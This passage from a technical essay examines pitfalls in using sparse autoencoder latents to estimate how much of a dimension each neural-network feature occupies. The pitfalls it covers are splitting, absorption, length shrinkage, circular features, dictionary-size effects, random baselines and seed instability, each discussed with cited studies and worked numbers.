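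An SAE may split a feature because this lowers its training loss, even if the data contain no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data with two true features, each a round cloud of points in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower sum of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary with two latents. Makelov and colleagues also found a yes-or-no attribute in the language model GPT-2 small that was split across at least ten latents.

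Absorption is harder to spot because the latents aren't duplicates. It can occur when one feature is active only if another is, as with "poodle" and "dog". Suppose "dog" has the vector (1, 0) and "poodle" has (0, 1), so each has a true share of 1. An SAE can use one latent with the vector (1, 0) for dogs that are not poodles and another with (1, 1) for poodles. It reconstructs every input perfectly, but the "dog" latent doesn't activate on poodles.

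If 5% of inputs contain a poodle and another 5% contain some other dog, the two latents are equally active, with shares of 0.5 for the first and 0.8 for the second. The sparsity penalty favours this arrangement because it lowers the average total activation. In Shi and colleagues' construction, the average falls from 0.15 to 0.10, or to about 0.12 if every direction must have length 1.

Chanin and colleagues found that, in the language model Gemma-2-2B, a latent for words beginning with S did not activate on the word "short", while a latent specific to that word did. In a wider set of SAEs, average rates of this effect, called absorption, reached about 0.35 and rose with dictionary size and sparsity. These rates come from a single spelling task and depend on thresholds that the researchers set by hand.

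SAEs with too few latents can also merge correlated features into one latent, a different error called hedging. If two orthogonal features merge into a latent halfway between them, and nothing else in the list overlaps with it, that latent has a share of 1. Each true feature also had a share of 1, so the error shows only in the total, which is one dimension too low. Shi and colleagues add that the network itself may have merged the features, in which case the SAE is right and a list based on the input data is wrong.

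### Lost and distorted lengths

SAE software often scales every direction to length 1, so that only the latent's activation reflects the feature's strength. Two features on one axis with true shares of 0.8 and 0.2 of a dimension then appear to have 0.5 each.

Multiplying each direction by the standard deviation of its activation restores a length, but some SAEs distort the activations. An L1 penalty on the total activation pushes every active latent towards zero. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this shrinkage by keeping the same latents active on each input and refitting their activations. Refitting raised the activations by 22.5% in an SAE with an L1 penalty, but changed them by only 0.05% in a TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest activations and has no such penalty.

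An L1 penalty changes the shares if it reduces strong and weak activations by a similar amount, as it does when the directions are orthogonal. If strengths of 1 and 0.5 both fall by 0.2, shares of 0.8 and 0.2 become about 0.88 and 0.12, so the weaker feature loses more than a third of its share. Shrinking all lengths by the same percentage doesn't change the shares.

### Features with more than one dimension

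The definition of D_i assumes that each feature has one direction. But Engels, Michaud and colleagues (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2025) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle.

Suppose a network represents the days of the week as seven vectors of equal length, evenly spaced on a circle. Each vector's share is 2/7 of a dimension, which measures how crowded the days are if they are seven separate features. If they are instead seven values of one two-dimensional feature, that feature may have both dimensions to itself, and the 7 only reflects how many points we listed. An SAE that covered the same circle with 14 evenly spaced latents would give each a share of 1/7. Because the shares add up to 2 in both cases, it is better to report the group's total share and the number of dimensions it spans.

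Even the share of 2/7 depends on which part of the hidden vectors we use. Engels and colleagues note that the weekday representations also vary in intensity, so they form a shape closer to a cone than a circle. If each vector's component along the cone's axis is as long as its component in the plane of the circle, each weekday's share rises from 2/7 (about 0.29) to 0.38. Subtracting the average of the seven vectors removes the component along the axis and brings the share back to 2/7.

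Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts or parts that are never active together. Exact tests rarely succeed on real data, so they calculate two scores. For the weekdays in GPT-2, the parts shared at least 0.95 bits of information at every rotation of the plane, which is evidence that they are not independent. At most 47.5% of the points fell in a narrow band around any one line. A large fraction would suggest parts that are active at different times. The weekdays, months and years were among the highest-scoring groups.

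Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing only the circular part of a layer's activation with that from another prompt had most of the effect of replacing the whole activation. The evidence for GPT-2 is weaker. As Shi and colleagues point out, GPT-2 has clear circles but answered only 8 of 49 such questions about days correctly, and Engels and colleagues did not test whether it uses the circles.

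You can't tell from a circle alone whether there is one feature or several. Prieto and colleagues produced a circle by compressing twelve correlated features, one for each month. They also found that ReLU networks with two or three hidden dimensions had overlaps similar to those of linear networks when the correlations followed a figure of eight or a sphere. Elhage and colleagues found that features that are rarely active together tend to share an orthogonal block when there isn't room for all of them, so seven separate features for the days of the week could also end up in one small subspace.

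Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two reasons why features share dimensions. Features for marine biology and abstract algebra might share dimensions because the two topics rarely come up together, while features for weekdays might share them because the network needs to represent the order of the days. D_i can be the same in both cases, so to tell them apart we have to test whether the arrangement of the features affects what the network does.

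SAEs usually spread a curved feature over many latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examines five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, all of which explained more than 85% of the variance. The latents for a curved feature were partly redundant and far outnumbered the dimensions it occupied. Each latent covered part of the curve, and its share of a dimension would depend on how many others covered the same part.

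### How dictionary size fixes the average

The researcher chooses the number of latents, and this choice almost determines the average share. The shares add up to at most the number of dimensions, so their mean can't exceed m/n. For a layer with 768 dimensions, the highest possible mean and the mean for random directions of equal length are:

| Latents | Highest possible mean | Mean for random directions |
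|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.188 | 0.158 |
| 16,384 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| 65,536 | 0.0117 | 0.0116 |

Training SAEs of all three sizes on the same layer of the same network could give average shares of 0.16, 0.045 and 0.012. A low average share is therefore not evidence that the network crowds its features.

The same problem affects fixed thresholds. Bal treated a share below 0.1 as a sign that a feature might be missing. In a toy model with 160 features in 20 dimensions and a sparsity of 0.99, every feature had a reported share of about 0.08, but the features' average squared length was 1.40, so the network clearly still represented them. Bal describes this as a separate regime of "diffuse sharing".

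The highest possible mean in that model is 0.125, and random directions would give about 0.112. Bal's printed formula also contains the normalisation mistake that divides each share by the squared length. If the code does the same, the correct share is about 0.08 × 1.40 = 0.112, the same as for random directions. The supposed regime may then just be many vectors spread about as evenly as random ones.

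### High scores from nearly random directions

A good score on standard SAE tests may not mean that the directions are accurate enough for calculating D_i. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B by training SAEs whose directions could not move freely. One version kept the directions fixed at random values, and another let them move but required a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The results below are for one layer and one type of SAE, averaged over three seeds.

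| Directions | Explained variance | Concept detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Concept detection measures how well a single latent identifies a property such as sentiment, where guessing scores 0.50. Editing measures whether changing latents alters one fact about a subject without altering others. Sparse autoencoders that stayed close to their random initial weights scored 0.88 on automated interpretability tests, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

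Korznikov and colleagues calculate that, in 2,304 dimensions, the chance of a randomly oriented feature having a cosine of 0.8 or more with any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. Yet SAEs whose directions had to stay that close to their starting directions still did well on most of the tests.

These results don't show that fully trained SAEs learn nothing. The abstract compares the trained SAE with whichever restricted version did best on each test, and no single version matched it on all of them. Across the layers and models tested, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons and were significantly better at concept detection in 21 and at editing in 20. But an SAE's high score on these tests isn't enough to justify calculating overlaps from its directions.

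### Testing on known features first

The first check is to run the whole calculation on data whose features are known. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide a standard dataset for this, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features occur much more often than others, some are correlated, and 10,880 belong to hierarchies like "dog" and "poodle". They recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 GPU.

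No sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovered the features perfectly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used SAE latents to detect the true features, the best type of SAE reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of about 0.88, while supervised probes reached 0.97.

Controls help locate the source of an error. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses three kinds on this dataset: SAEs with random weights, an SAE with its directions shuffled among the latents, and an "oracle" with the true directions and activations of the first 4,096 features.

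The oracle isolates the effect of missing features from that of all other errors. With every vector at length 1, it gives shares of about 0.16, while the true shares among all 16,384 features are about 0.045. Even a perfect SAE of the recommended size would therefore give shares more than three times the true values. Shuffling the directions doesn't change the distribution of unit-length shares, because the list contains the same vectors in a different order, so a histogram of these shares can't show whether latents have the right directions.

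The dataset is more informative if we take lengths from activations. A feature that is active on 40% of inputs with a strength of 5 has a variance of about 6, and all the features together have a variance of about 1 in each dimension. Its share is therefore about 0.86, while the rarest features have shares below 0.01. We can plot the calculated shares against these known shares.

SynthSAEBench can't show whether the calculation would recover fractions such as 1/2 or 2/5, because its feature vectors are nearly random unit vectors with no other geometry. Testing this requires a toy model whose features form pairs and pentagons. Bal trained SAEs on a toy model that represented 22 features in eight dimensions. A TopK SAE with four active latents per input found all 22 in each of three runs. With 13 active latents, the SAE found only 11% of them, even though its reconstruction error was about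 30 times lower. Choosing the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error would therefore have given much worse shares.

Matching latents to features also needs care with antipodal pairs. Bal counted a feature as found if a latent had a cosine of at least 0.9 with it, ignoring the sign, so one latent could match both features in a pair. A list with only that latent for the pair would give it a share of 1, whereas the two features have one half each. Bal also found that 2 of the 22 matching latents in a well-trained SAE never activated when their feature was present. The sign of the cosine and the activations of each match are therefore worth checking.

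If the method fails on known features, we have no reason to trust it on a language model. If it succeeds, we know it can work when features are single directions and the SAE settings suit the data, but we still don't know whether those conditions hold for the language model.

### Restoring lengths and merging duplicates

For a trained network, the next step is to restore the lengths from activations on a large, representative sample of inputs. With an L1 penalty, the activations should be refitted first, as in Bal's test. Restoring the lengths prevents rare or weak latents from counting as much as strong ones. It doesn't correct wrong directions. It also doesn't reveal absorption, since the shares of 0.5 and 0.8 for "dog" and "poodle" were already calculated with lengths from activations.

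We can then look for duplicate latents. Engels and colleagues link any two latents whose directions have a cosine above a threshold, and treat each connected set as a group. If a group lies almost on one line, we can add up its latents' contributions on each input and replace the group with a single vector whose length is the standard deviation of the total. Recalculating D_i with the merged vectors shows how much of a low share came from splitting. If a group spans a plane or a larger space, merging it into one vector would lose its structure, so we should leave its latents unmerged and report their total share.

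The result can depend heavily on the cosine threshold used to group features. If the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62. A threshold of 0.6 links all seven into one group, including pairs that point in almost opposite directions, while a threshold of 0.7 links none of them. Cosines may also be the wrong measure for grouping. Shi and colleagues report that in Llama-3.1-8B, cosines failed to separate groups for colours, days and temperatures, but statistics on which latents are active together succeeded.

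Merging latents can rule out near-identical latents as the cause of a low share, but it doesn't show whether two similar latents are copies of one feature or two features that the network represents in nearly the same direction.

### Comparing with random directions

Once the lengths of the vectors in the list are final, we can compare the latents' shares with the random baseline for those lengths. If the shares look the same as the baseline, they reflect only the number and lengths of the vectors. A latent whose share is well below its random value overlaps with the others more than chance would predict, possibly because some duplicates remain in the list, while one whose share is well above it has unusually little overlap.

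Completely random directions may be too easy a comparison for D_i, because activations in a trained network vary much more along some directions than others. Korznikov and colleagues also drew random directions with the same covariance as the activations, which is a stricter baseline. Suppose 16,384 of these directions in 768 dimensions overlap as much as completely random directions would in 200 dimensions. Their average share would be about 0.012 instead of 0.045, even though none of them represents a feature.

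A difference from both baselines rules out chance as the whole explanation, but the structure could still come from the SAE's own training rather than from the network. Korznikov and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs produced apparent features when trained on language models with random weights. Training an SAE on such a model and calculating D_i in the same way would show how much of the difference appears when the network has learned no features.

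### Changing the dictionary size and the seed

To test whether a feature's share depends on dictionary size, we can train SAEs with different numbers of latents and follow the same features across them. We should compare each share with the random value for its dictionary, since all shares tend to fall as the dictionary grows. If a feature's share halves whenever the number of latents doubles, it reflects the size of the dictionary. If it stays at 0.5 while the random value falls from 0.16 to 0.01, dictionary size doesn't explain it. Even then, all the dictionaries might have missed the same rare features, in which case the true share would be lower.

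Repeating the training with different random seeds shows whether the directions depend on the initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on activations from one part of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs were less stable than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. The survey reports a smaller test by Leask and colleagues, in which 94% of 3,072 latents had a match in a second SAE.

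Leask and colleagues counted two directions as a match if their cosine was 0.7 or more, which allows them to differ by up to about 46°. This threshold is strict enough for recognising a feature but too loose for calculating D_i. If we estimate one vector of an antipodal pair with an error of 46°, both calculated shares rise from 0.5 to 0.67.

A comparison of two SAEs should cover both shares and directions, because the shares can match when the directions differ. Suppose one SAE has two orthogonal latents and another has the same pair turned by 45° in the same plane. All four latents have a share of 1 if nothing else overlaps with them, but no latent in the first SAE has a cosine above 0.71 with any latent in the second.

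Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, similarly found that latents that didn't reappear with a new seed tended to lie in low-dimensional subspaces that did reappear. Each of these latents had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions. An unstable latent therefore shouldn't get its own share, but the total share of its group may still be meaningful.

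The runs must start from independent random directions. Shi and colleagues describe one type of SAE that appeared very stable only because every run began from the same starting point. Even with independent starts, agreement between seeds can't rule out errors that lower the training loss, because every run is trained to minimise that loss. If absorption lowers the sparsity penalty, every seed could give shares of 0.5 and 0.8 for "dog" and "poodle", even though each feature has a whole dimension to itself.
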